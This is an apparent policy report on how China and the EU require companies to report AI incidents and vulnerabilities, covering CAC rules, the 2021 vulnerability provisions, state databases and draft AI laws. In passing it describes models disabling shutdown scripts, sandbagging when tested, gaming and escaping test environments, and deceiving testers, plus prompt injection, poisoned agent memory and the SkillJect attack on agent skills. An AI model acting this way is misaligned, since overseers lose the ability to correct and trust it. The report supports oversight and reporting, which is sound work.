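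This reading is possible but strained. Lawmakers wrote the provision for weaknesses in network products, and neither law defines a defect in terms of a model's aims or behaviour. If an agent tried something forbidden and failed, the company could plausibly argue that the product's safeguards had worked. The provision also fits a model on the market better than one still in testing, where developers may first see such behaviour.

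The guidance written for AI doesn't close the gap either. AI Safety in China found no mention of humans losing control of AI in the emergency guide. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy document on AI agents, which calls for users to keep final control over key decisions and for companies to make agents' important actions traceable. But Legal 500 concludes that China has no binding rules specifically for agents and that the existing patchwork of rules is poorly suited to risks such as loss of user control. Traceable actions would help an investigator reconstruct an event, but someone would first have to report it.

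Companies also don't always have to report physical or psychological harm. A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose may injure a patient while its network runs normally and its data stays secure. Wrong medical advice isn't necessarily unlawful content, so the 2023 measures may not require a report. If the chatbot is registered as a medical device, the rules on adverse events apply, but a general chatbot giving the same advice has no such registration.

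*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes, among its criteria for comparing countries, whether reporting rules explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or early signs of major risks. The CAC's measures don't meet that criterion because they apply only once harm has occurred. To cover the agent that a safeguard stopped, a new rule would need a trigger based on what the model did or attempted, such as disabling its monitoring or using access it was told not to use.

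## What happens in China when someone finds a vulnerability?

China's vulnerability rules apply at an earlier stage than its incident rules. A company that finds a security flaw in its own software must tell MIIT within two days, even if no attacker has used the flaw and no fix exists. This duty comes from provisions on security vulnerabilities in network products, which MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry) issued in July 2021. The provisions took effect that September, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still list them in *Cybersecurity 2026* as part of China's cybersecurity framework.

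The provisions are the closest existing precedent for what Wang wants AI companies to do with vulnerabilities. They suit ordinary software bugs in AI products but are poorly suited to weaknesses in the models themselves.

### From discovery to publication

The provisions apply to makers of hardware and software, network operators, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes vulnerabilities. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the duties of each group.

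Suppose an outside security researcher in China discovers that a Chinese chatbot app lets strangers open other users' uploaded files. The provisions encourage but do not require the researcher to notify the app's maker and to file a report with MIIT's platform or one of three other state bodies. The maker must keep a channel open for receiving vulnerability reports and store its logs of them for at least six months.

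Once the company learns of the flaw, it must immediately check whether the flaw is real and how much damage it could do. It must report the flaw to MIIT's platform within two days, in this case by Wednesday. The repair has to be "timely" but has no fixed deadline, so MIIT will often know about a flaw before a fix exists. If the flaw is in another firm's component, the company must alert that firm. If users need to install an update, the company must warn them, explain what to do and offer technical support.

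A bank that only runs the chatbot has to verify and repair flaws in its systems, but Duan and Xie list no duty for it to report them to MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) read the rules more broadly in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They say companies must also report flaws in the products they use.

The researcher may not publish until the maker has acted. A researcher who thinks the public needs to know sooner must assess the matter with the maker and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which then take charge of publication. Any publication must include a fix or a precaution. The researcher may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made for attacks. During major national events, the researcher may publish only with the police ministry's approval.

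Researchers in many countries give makers time to repair a flaw before publishing it. China differs in requiring the maker to report the flaw to the state during that time. Cary and Del Rosso note that reporting in the United States is voluntary and goes mainly to companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

The provisions also bar the researcher from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in an American program may therefore tell the American company, but not a foreign security firm or government. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a report by the American security company Recorded Future, describes the rules as prohibiting disclosure to foreign entities and omits this exception. MIIT may still receive the details when a researcher uses the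 exception, because a foreign maker that does business in China has two days to report what the researcher told it.

The authorities first warn a maker that neglects its duties and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if serious harm follows, they can fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan and the person in charge between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. These amounts date from 2021, before the latest amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, and may have changed.

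### The Log4j case

The best-known dispute over the rules concerned a flaw in someone else's product. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's computing business, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that many servers use to record their activity. Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, but not MIIT, which learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later. In December MIIT suspended cooperation with Alibaba Cloud on its threat-sharing platform for six months.

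It is not obvious which rule Alibaba Cloud broke. It was allowed to tell Apache, because Apache provides Log4j, and according to Duan and Xie's summary, the rules only encourage outsiders who find a flaw to inform MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that researchers seem to have a duty to report flaws in other companies' code. MIIT may instead have regarded Alibaba Cloud as the provider of services that contained Log4j, in which case the two-day deadline would have applied.

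Suspending a partnership is also not among the penalties that Duan and Xie list for makers. MIIT may have been enforcing its expectations of a partner rather than the provisions themselves. Either way, other companies could see that they risked losing their standing with the ministry if they reported a flaw only to the people who could fix it, as one of China's largest technology firms had done.

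### Where the reports go

Three state databases matter most, and their names are easy to confuse. The descriptions below follow Cary and Del Rosso, whose information dates from 2023.

| Database | Who runs it | Where its reports come from | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB, the platform that receives the mandatory reports | MIIT | Makers, and others who choose to report | MIIT, the police ministry and the national computer emergency team; some users can see some reports |
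| CNVD | The national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC | Volunteers, partner platforms and MIIT | Partner organisations early, the public later |
| CNNVD | The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service | Member companies and volunteers | The ministry; the public sees flaws already known from other sources |

MIIT's platform has separate databases for general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology used by the government, connected vehicles and mobile apps. It does not publish the flaws it receives. The provisions require MIIT to share them with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, whose own database distributes data to technical partners. In 2023 these partners included the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security bureau that handles software vulnerabilities, and Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have connected to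 the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. An intelligence service can therefore obtain a report that a company sent only to MIIT.

The same channels are also used for defence. CNVD recorded 363 vulnerabilities in one week of May 2025, 181 of them high-risk, according to its weekly bulletin. That week it also alerted banks, insurers, energy companies and telecom operators to problems in their systems, and had CNCERT/CC's regional branches verify and deal with 623 cases affecting important local organisations. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that a shared database could let security firms detect attacks on a flaw before a fix exists, though they could not confirm that firms have full access to MIIT's reports.

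### Do reported flaws reach state hackers?

Most of the evidence dates from 2017 to 2023 and describes a system that has since changed. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker doesn't know about or that has no fix yet. Zero-days are valuable to an intelligence service because the target has no ready defence. They lose that value once the maker fixes the flaw and users update, so a service that relies on them needs a steady supply.

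In 2017 Recorded Future studied how long CNNVD, a Chinese database, took to publish vulnerabilities. It was generally quicker than its American counterpart, so its delays with some dangerous flaws stood out. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the statistical pattern indicated that the Ministry of State Security probably passed such flaws to its hacking teams and delayed publishing them. In 2018 Recorded Future reported that China had altered the public data to conceal the ministry's influence. The 2017 study is hard to repeat because every flaw CNNVD now publishes can be traced to another public source. It also predates the mandatory reports by four years and concerns a different database.

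Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called the 2021 provisions a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso cite the finding but caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The groups might have used more zero-days for other reasons, such as better researchers or more ambitious targets.

In 2023, Cary and Del Rosso worked instead from membership lists, official handbooks and database websites. CNNVD had 151 member companies, up from 15 in 2016, and each had to meet a yearly quota. Top-tier companies had to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Adding up the minimums for all members, they calculated that the companies employed at least 1,190 researchers and supplied the ministry with at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141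 critical ones. They derived these figures from the membership rules and had no count of what the companies actually sent. They also concluded that the ministry "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws for offensive use, but they inferred this from what kind of agency it is.

Cary and Del Rosso also found that CNVD published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. CNVD might have been waiting for makers to produce fixes. Cary and Del Rosso suspect instead that MIIT was not passing reports on to the makers, because otherwise the makers would have fixed the flaws and CNVD would have published them. One foreign company told them that it submitted its own flaws to MIIT, received no reports from others in return, and heard from far fewer researchers in China than before. That fits their explanation, but it is only one company's experience.

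USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by a commission that advises the US Congress, goes further and states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. In leaked chats reported by Insurance Journal (2025), employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. The chats support the idea that security agencies seek out newly discovered flaws, but they concern a contest, not companies' mandatory reports.

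The newest figures don't clearly show the rise one would expect if mandatory reports were feeding attacks. Recorded Future counted 12 zero-days used by groups linked to China in 2023 and five in 2024. For 2025, it had counted ten, out of 104 worldwide, when it published its analysis. The company suggests that China is stockpiling flaws for a crisis, and points to CNNVD's growing network of members, fewer public disclosures and more secretive hacking contests. It also admits that outsiders see only some of the zero-days in use. The stockpiling theory is plausible but hard to disprove, because it can be made to fit both heavy and light use.

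China has said little in response. When Cary and Del Rosso asked CNCERT/CC for comment, it referred them to its press-release website. Together, these studies make it likely that Chinese intelligence can see many reported flaws and has exploited some that it received through its own database. None of them traces an individual flaw from a company's mandatory report to MIIT to an attack.

AI could make the databases more valuable to both attackers and defenders. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, told a conference in 2026 that automated tools had made finding vulnerabilities a hundred times faster and cut the cost to less than a thousandth, citing Anthropic's Mythos model. Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) also quotes him as calling for China to develop its own ability to find flaws with AI. Zhou sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in raising alarm. But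 even if the increase were much smaller, MIIT would receive many more reports, each about a flaw that may still be unpatched.

### Bugs and model flaws

If a chatbot app exposes its users' files because of an ordinary software bug, engineers can find the faulty code, correct it and release a new version. A flaw in the model itself usually can't be traced to a single faulty line, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. A company can respond to a "jailbreak", a phrasing that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, by retraining the model or filtering its inputs. This makes the trick harder to use, but a variation may still work.

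Chinese regulators recognise the problem. In September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described some of AI's weaknesses as inherent and hard to eradicate. Wang explained, according to CCTV's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), that engineers struggle to see how a model reaches its results or to locate a fault, and that a tiny change to the input can produce a wrong answer. Wang added that the most capable models had become so good at finding vulnerabilities that they were disrupting a security system built around patches.

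An MIIT warning from July 2026 shows how well the existing system handles a problem in conventional software. Securities Times's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* reports that the ministry's vulnerability platform had found what it called a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to MIIT, a built-in monitoring mechanism sent users' location and identity information to a remote server without their consent. The notice advised users to uninstall the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, or upgrade to a version without the code. Claude Code is an AI tool, but the alleged defect was in its software, so MIIT could identify exactly which versions had it and explain how to remove it.

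The 2021 provisions are much harder to apply when the flaw is in the model:

| Step | Bug in a chatbot app | Flaw in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Engineers reproduce the fault | The model may fail on one attempt and not on the next |
| Report within two days | One bug, one report | Each new phrasing might or might not count as a new vulnerability |
| Repair | A new version removes the bug | Retraining and filters may only reduce the problem |
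| Warn users | "Install the update" | Users may have no update to install, only the option of trusting the model with less |
| Publish | After the repair | No clear date, if the repair is never complete |

One can reasonably argue that the provisions cover at least some model flaws. They apply to software, which includes chatbots, and an attacker can exploit a weakness in a chatbot's model over the internet just as they could exploit a bug. A company could meet the duty to repair by adding a filter. The argument is strongest when someone deliberately manipulates a model to steal data or take over an account. It is much weaker when a model invents facts or gives biased answers, because nobody is attacking the model.

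Read strictly, the ban on early publication could also stop a researcher from ever describing a model flaw that the maker can't fully repair. Chinese researchers nevertheless publish work on attacks against AI systems. *SkillJect*, a paper described by AI Safety in China, presents a method of hiding malicious code in the add-on packages of programming agents. The method succeeded 95 per cent of the time across four models, compared with 11 per cent for a cruder attack. The publication of such papers suggests that the authorities either don't regard general weaknesses of models as product vulnerabilities or choose not to enforce the ban against academic work.

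A maker must warn downstream manufacturers about a flaw that requires them to act, but Alibaba can't identify everyone who has built on its open-weight Qwen models. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Qwen is allowed to tell Alibaba, but it is unclear whether they may also tell a foreign company whose product is based on Qwen. The exception for foreign recipients covers only the provider of the affected product, so the answer depends on whether the flaw counts as being in Qwen, the foreign product, or both.

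### Warnings about agents and a database for AI

AI agents combine the two kinds of weakness. An agent might mistake a malicious instruction in a web page for a command from its user, which is a flaw in the model. The damage depends on the software around the model, including which files the agent can open and whether it needs permission to act. Engineers may be unable to prevent the mistake, but they can restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

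Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings in 2026 about OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular early that year. Wang Lihong said that such agents have system-level permissions and can run commands and retrieve files across networks. Wang also said that many of their add-on "skills" had confirmed security risks. An attacker who takes over the agent could use it to spy on its owner or break into other systems.

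*AI Safety in China* describes the authorities as moving from one-off warnings to a more systematic approach. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, starting with a general security framework. MIIT is also planning standards. Leida Finance's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reports that these include security requirements for the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models to outside tools and data. Such standards could limit the harm from a model flaw without requiring anyone to remove it.

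Former MIIT chief engineer Zhao Zhiguo went further at the same conference as Zhou, saying that the risk from agents had widened from technical faults to loss of control over decisions, and that it was still unclear how to classify an agent's unauthorised actions. A vulnerability database might have no category for an agent that exceeds its instructions when no attacker is involved.

China now has a vulnerability database specifically for AI. Chongqing Daily's *如何应对人工智能安全漏洞 院士专家来渝论道* (2026) reports that the organisers of a conference in Chongqing named the first technical support units for a "national AI security vulnerability database" on 22 September 2026. Sina Finance's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) links this database to CNNVD, which it says chose 360 for its work in finding AI vulnerabilities, giving early warning of them and reporting them. If Cary and Del Rosso are right that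 the Ministry of State Security runs CNNVD, the ministry also backs the AI database.

The announcements did not define an AI vulnerability, so it is unclear whether the database accepts flaws in models or only bugs in AI software. They also did not mention any duty on AI developers to report to the database. The supporting companies are security firms, as in CNNVD's older network. Another of them, Venustech, said it had earned its place through its work on AI vulnerabilities during 2026.

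The industry is organising as well. In July Venustech joined a new alliance for governing AI vulnerabilities. According to ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员 共筑AI安全生态* (2026), the alliance aims to standardise how members discover, report, disclose and share them. On 10 November, a week after Wang's briefing, MIIT's platform and 18 privately or institutionally run platforms that collect vulnerabilities signed a self-discipline pact. Its 18 articles cover the handling of flaws from collection to publication, according to TMTPost's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The pact concerns network products in general, so the status of flaws in AI models remains unclear.

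MIIT is relying at least partly on testing to deal with flaws in models. In July, one of its research centres began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks, including data leaks, invented facts and jailbreaks. A benchmark can measure how often a model fails and whether a new version does better, so it suits weaknesses that developers can reduce but not remove. But it measures only the risks its designers have thought of, and it doesn't require companies to tell MIIT when someone discovers a new one.

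## What might the new law's reporting rules look like?

The government has published no draft of the AI law, so the best clues to its reporting rules are TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) and draft AI laws by legal scholars. The framework is official but non-binding guidance that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, wrote under the CAC's direction. It shows which dangers officials have in mind, and the scholars' drafts show how lawyers might turn such concerns into duties.

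### The official framework

Companies have reasons to follow the framework anyway. In CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to measure a company. Wen also said companies that adopt it voluntarily will earn more trust from users.

One of its five principles, on preventing loss of control, calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, had endorsed almost the same list at a study session in April 2025. AI Safety in China called this one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document up to then. The NDRC's spokesman repeated the idea in July 2026. Wang's remark about reporting fits a policy that the party leadership had backed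 for a year and a half, so it was probably not a passing thought.

The framework's safety guidelines cover four stages of an AI system: developing the model, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. Version 1.0 sorted its guidelines by type of organisation. Version 2.0 switched to stages, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sorting by stage would help with a question that Wang left open. A bank that adapts another company's model and offers it to customers both deploys and runs an application, so the guidelines for both stages apply to it, whether or not it counts as a developer.

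The framework's list of risks is especially useful for incident reporting because it includes harmless misbehaviour that the CAC's existing measures miss. Under "behaviour that deviates from expectations", it lists models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions.

The framework illustrates this with cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled their shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some exploited faults in the test environment to try to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems. This last example closely resembles the OpenAI case that Phoenix linked to Wang's plans.

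Legislators could start from this list, but the risks on it are not specific enough to serve as legal triggers for reporting. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether a company must report one refusal to shut down in ten thousand test runs.

TC260 recognises weaknesses in models as well as in software. It describes attackers who exploit a model's flaws with malicious instructions, and it separately covers vulnerabilities in chips, programming tools and the add-on skills that agents use. It also warns that people can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms in open-source models and that developers can't repair every copy. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that abuse of open-source models and loss of control were already growing concerns in 2025.

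The framework grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and an appendix sets out the grading principles. SESEC lists the same criteria for version 2.0, which had five levels (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious). By these criteria, an agent that manages a province's electricity supply should rank far above a homework helper in one school. These grades describe potential harm, while the CAC's four-level scale for cybersecurity incidents rates events that have already happened. A law could use both, for example by requiring operators of high-risk systems to report near misses and other operators to report only actual harm.

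The biggest change since version 2.0 is the attention to agents. Wen told CCTV that version 1.0 focused on risks in the technology and its uses, while version 2.0 added effects on employment and ethics. Version 3.0 responds to models that carry out tasks and can therefore cause harm in the physical world. It covers agents and robots in separate sections and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

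The section on agents traces their failures to four sources, which could also help investigators sort incident reports. Suppose an agent sends money to the wrong person:

| Source of the failure | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief stole the agent's credentials, or its owner gave it too much access |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstood the instruction |
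| Tools | A payment tool returned false data |
| Memory | Someone had planted a false account number in the agent's stored notes |

The loss is the same in each case, but the fix and the company best placed to make it differ. A report that recorded only the loss would do little to help other companies with the same weakness.

### The Academy of Social Sciences draft

Scholars' drafts sometimes feed directly into official bills, but they can also have little effect on the final law. In the early 2000s, a government office asked a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences to work on a privacy law. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years, and little of the draft's text is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Graham Webster describes this case in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023).

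Another team at the Academy, led by Zhou Hui, published a model AI law in August 2023 and revised it in April 2024 and March 2025. The first version is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It divides the industry into "researchers and developers", who make AI, and "providers", who offer it to users. Article 34 sets out what each must do after an incident.

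Suppose a hospital and a pharmacy both offer chatbots based on the same medical model, and the hospital discovers that its chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose. If this counts as an *anquan* incident, the hospital must act immediately, inform its users and report to the responsible authority. Its report must explain how the incident happened, how far its effects reached, what the hospital has done, what users can do and how to contact the hospital. The hospital must also notify the model's developer, who must immediately evaluate the problem. If it arose during development, the developer must warn the pharmacy and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is solved. The pharmacy must then take its own precautions.

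Under Article 34, providers report incidents to the authority. A developer that discovers an incident must fix it and notify providers, but Article 34 does not require the developer to tell the government. This often makes no difference, because many companies both develop models and offer them to users. But a model still in testing may have no provider. If such a model broke out of its test environment, the developer could argue that Article 34 did not require a report to anyone.

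The provider may decide not to notify users if it can effectively prevent harm to them, although the authority can overrule that decision. Existing law has a similar exception for leaks of personal information. Article 34 does not set a severity threshold or a deadline in hours. It refers to "relevant national regulations", so the government would have to set both elsewhere.

Article 33 encourages outsiders to notify the developer or provider of vulnerabilities. Companies must manage vulnerabilities under the relevant regulations and ensure that they are "remedied and appropriately disclosed in a timely manner". Today that would presumably mean following the 2021 provisions. Article 34 requires a provider to tell the developer about a defect even if it has caused no harm, and requires the developer to warn other providers if the defect is in its own work.

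Borrowing Article 34 would spread warnings quickly, but its duty to suspend a product suits ordinary bugs better than flaws in models. Read literally, the article could keep a model off the market indefinitely if its developer can reduce a flaw but not eliminate it. Legislators would probably have to limit suspension to serious dangers.

The draft is weaker on the public disclosure of risks that Wang wanted. Article 35 lists what providers must tell people before they use an AI service, including its purpose, its basic workings and how to seek redress. The list does not include known dangers, though other laws could add them. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in DigiChina, pointed to a separate rule for foundation models, general models that serve many applications. An independent body with mostly external members would have to produce a "social responsibility report" on them every year.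 If the body published its reports, users could learn about risks that the developer would prefer not to disclose.

A company could also lose its permit over an incident. Under the draft, the state would keep a "negative list" of risky AI products and services, and companies would need a permit even to start researching them. If a permit holder broke the law and had a major incident or several smaller ones, the authority could suspend the permit and order corrections by a deadline. It could revoke the permit if the company missed the deadline or had another incident. The threat of losing a permit should make companies more careful, but it also gives a company under suspension a strong reason to hide its next incident.

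The third version of the model law offers a partial remedy. According to AI Safety in China, Article 70 of that version protects whistleblowers who report potential major harm, security risks or violations such as deliberately distorted safety assessments. Developers, providers and users of AI must set up internal reporting systems, and the central government departments in charge of AI must open their own channels. The article prohibits retaliation and provides for penalties. An engineer could then alert the authorities to an incident that managers had decided to conceal. AI Safety in China says the article resembles draft legislation in California, and found few other changes to the model law's safety provisions.

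### The Nanjing and Zhejiang drafts

A Nanjing University group's draft from April 2026 deliberately leaves details to ministry rules and other lower-level rules. AI Safety in China describes it as a short "basic law" of 13 pages, compared with about 30 each for the Academy's draft and the one by Zhang Linghan's group at the China University of Political Science and Law. The Nanjing draft's lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. Under that plan, the threshold and deadline for incident reports would probably go into the risk statute or the rules below it.

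The Nanjing draft suggests which companies might face the strictest duties. Article 26 classes AI as high-risk if it affects people's lives, safety, major property or fundamental rights, or if it operates in fields such as healthcare, finance, education and critical infrastructure. The high-risk category also includes systems whose capacity for mass dissemination or "social mobilization" could create systemic risk. Articles 29 to 36 give separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users. This division is finer than Wang's and would let legislators treat a bank that deploys a model differently from the company that supplies it.

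The newest proposal comes from Zhejiang University, where the drafters visited more than 20 companies and cut the text from 174 articles to 99 before releasing version 1.0 on 24 September 2026. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital rule of law, explained the central idea in Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Sun argued that the danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is and what task people give it, rather than from the system's power.

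The draft separately grades a system's ability to act, its "cognitive maturity" and the impact of its task. An AI that reads medical scans quickly, for example, may suit routine cases but not rare diseases that demand more complex reasoning. Ability to act has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. Cognitive maturity, which includes accuracy, recognition of unusual inputs and resistance to attack, also has four. Impact has three, and the draft presumes that tasks affecting matters such as health, liberty, employment or public safety belong in the highest.

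These grades could help regulators decide how to respond to a report. If a diagnostic system repeatedly missed tumours, they might lower its maturity grade and restrict it to simpler work. Sun prefers this to scrapping a weak system. The draft requires a new assessment when the system or its task changes, so an update might also change the company's duties. But Sun acknowledged that the team had yet to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Until it does, two inspectors could easily give the same product different grades.

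Version 2.0, released on 7 November, four days after Wang's briefing, deals with agents. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (Yang Feng, 2026) describes rules on what users can authorise an agent to do, when a human must confirm an action and who is liable for mistakes. An agent authorised only to compare restaurant prices may not place an order. Transfers, deletions of important data and other actions with serious or irreversible effects require human confirmation or limits that the user sets beforehand.

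The Zhejiang draft also gives users a way to find out what happened. Companies must keep the records needed to investigate serious incidents and settle foreseeable disputes. If an agent pays a bill twice, the user can ask what the agent was authorised to do, what it did and what resulted. The company holding the records should normally answer within 15 working days, but it can summarise or redact them to protect trade secrets. The company that serves the user must accept the complaint even if it blames another firm's model or tool. Accepting the complaint does not make it liable for the whole loss, as each company pays according to its fault, its control over the failed step and its contribution to the harm.

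Unlike a report to an authority, that system would help a person who already suspects a mistake but would not warn anyone else. Still, the records would make official reports more reliable, because an investigator could check a company's account against what the agent did.

Together, the drafts suggest answers to several questions that Wang left open:

| Question | Possible answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
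| Who reports an incident to the authorities? | The provider; the developer warns other providers | Academy, version 1.0 |
| Who receives the report? | The authority responsible for the matter, with a National AI Office in charge of AI overall | Academy, version 1.0 |
| Do the rules reach foreign companies? | Yes, if their activities affect China's security, public interest or people's rights | Academy, version 1.0 |
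| Who protects people who speak up? | The law bans retaliation, and central departments open channels for reports | Academy, version 3.0 |
| Which systems need stricter rules? | Those in high-risk fields or with a capacity for systemic harm | Nanjing |
| What evidence must companies keep? | Records for investigating serious incidents and settling disputes | Zhejiang, version 2.0 |

The Academy, Nanjing and Zhejiang groups agree that duties should depend on risk and on a company's role. They differ on how to manage the risk. The Academy relies on permits for a list of dangerous products, the Nanjing group on broad tiers with details left to later rules, and the Zhejiang group on repeated assessments of a particular system in a particular task. None of the provisions described here sets a deadline in hours for reporting an incident or requires the authority to publish what it learns.

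### One statute or many smaller rules?

Chinese scholars also disagree about whether such duties belong in one comprehensive law. Supporters of a single law often argue that AI risks cross ministry boundaries. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) warns that traditional legislation, in which each department manages its own field, tends to leave gaps. Sun similarly sees China moving from scattered to comprehensive legislation, and offers the Zhejiang group's matching principle as a way to keep the new law coherent.

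Companies might benefit too. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said the Zhejiang draft responded to complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before a product launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms. Incident reporting is one example of the duplication. After a hack, a bank may have to report the same leak to the CAC, the police and its financial regulator, each under a different rule. A statute could let the bank file one report that goes to all three, but if it did not override the older rules, the bank would have a fourth report to file.

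Zhi Zhenfeng, the Academy researcher who wants China to regulate field by field for now, told Legal Daily that AI's uses differ so much that targeted rules fit them better, and that a law covering everything may end up as a set of empty principles. Zhi also says small, quickly made rules have dealt with problems in algorithms, generative AI and facial recognition, and expects court cases and local experiments to provide material for a national law later. Two articles in state media went further in April 2026. According to AI Safety in China, they argued that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

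This dispute reflects the Collingridge dilemma, which several experts raised with Procuratorate Daily. When a technology is new, governments can still change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing course is difficult. Supporters of waiting emphasise the early lack of knowledge, while supporters of early legislation emphasise the difficulty of acting later. Incident reporting gives the government knowledge it would otherwise have to wait for, so even someone who thinks it too early for detailed safety rules can consistently support an early duty to report.

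China could also combine a general law with narrower rules. Chen Kun's basic law and the general framework that Dai Xin favours would both allow this. The newspaper reports an early consensus among scholars that China should neither attempt a comprehensive law all at once nor leave the technology unchecked. A combination makes sense for reporting. If the same model fails in a hospital and a bank, a common system could help officials notice the shared cause. But the two sectors need different reporting thresholds, because an error of a few units that is trivial in a bank balance could be fatal in a drug dose. A statute could create the duty and specify who receives the reports, while health and financial regulators set the thresholds.

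The government could also begin with a ministry rule, if it can find a legal basis for the new duties. For AI incidents that damage networks or data, the CAC could rely on the Cybersecurity Law, as it did for its existing measures. It would have a much weaker basis for making companies report a model that deceived its testers or tried and failed to escape their control. A new statute is therefore needed most for the duty to report those events.

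## What must be reported under EU law?

European Union (EU) law has three reporting duties that matter to AI companies, and two of them were in effect by early December 2026. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Makers of software and connected devices must report security flaws that attackers are already using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The third duty covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and emergency dispatch, but the EU has postponed the rules it depends on, so companies will not have to file reports under it before December 2027.

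The duties on models and on sensitive uses come from the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, passed in 2024. The duty on security flaws comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, a product-security law passed the same year. Both are regulations, which bind companies directly in all 27 member states, and both also cover foreign companies that sell there. Article 2 of the AI Act applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Chinese developer may therefore have to tell the EU about an incident that no Chinese rule requires it to report.

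### High-risk systems under Article 73

Under the AI Act, a system is normally high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control or the ranking of emergency calls. Some safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, are also high-risk. The "provider" normally files the incident reports. It develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the tool's maker is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

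Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The fundamental-rights category has no counterpart in China's cybersecurity measures. Under EU law, a recruitment tool that systematically rejects older applicants could cause a serious incident even if its software works normally and nobody loses data. China's measures set thresholds in yuan, minutes and numbers of people, while the EU definition leaves companies to judge what "serious" means. Both systems require a harmful result, so Article 73, like China's measures, doesn't cover cases where a safeguard stops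 an AI agent before it causes harm.

Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a copy of the amended text, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of people's rights that harms their collective interests in several member states.

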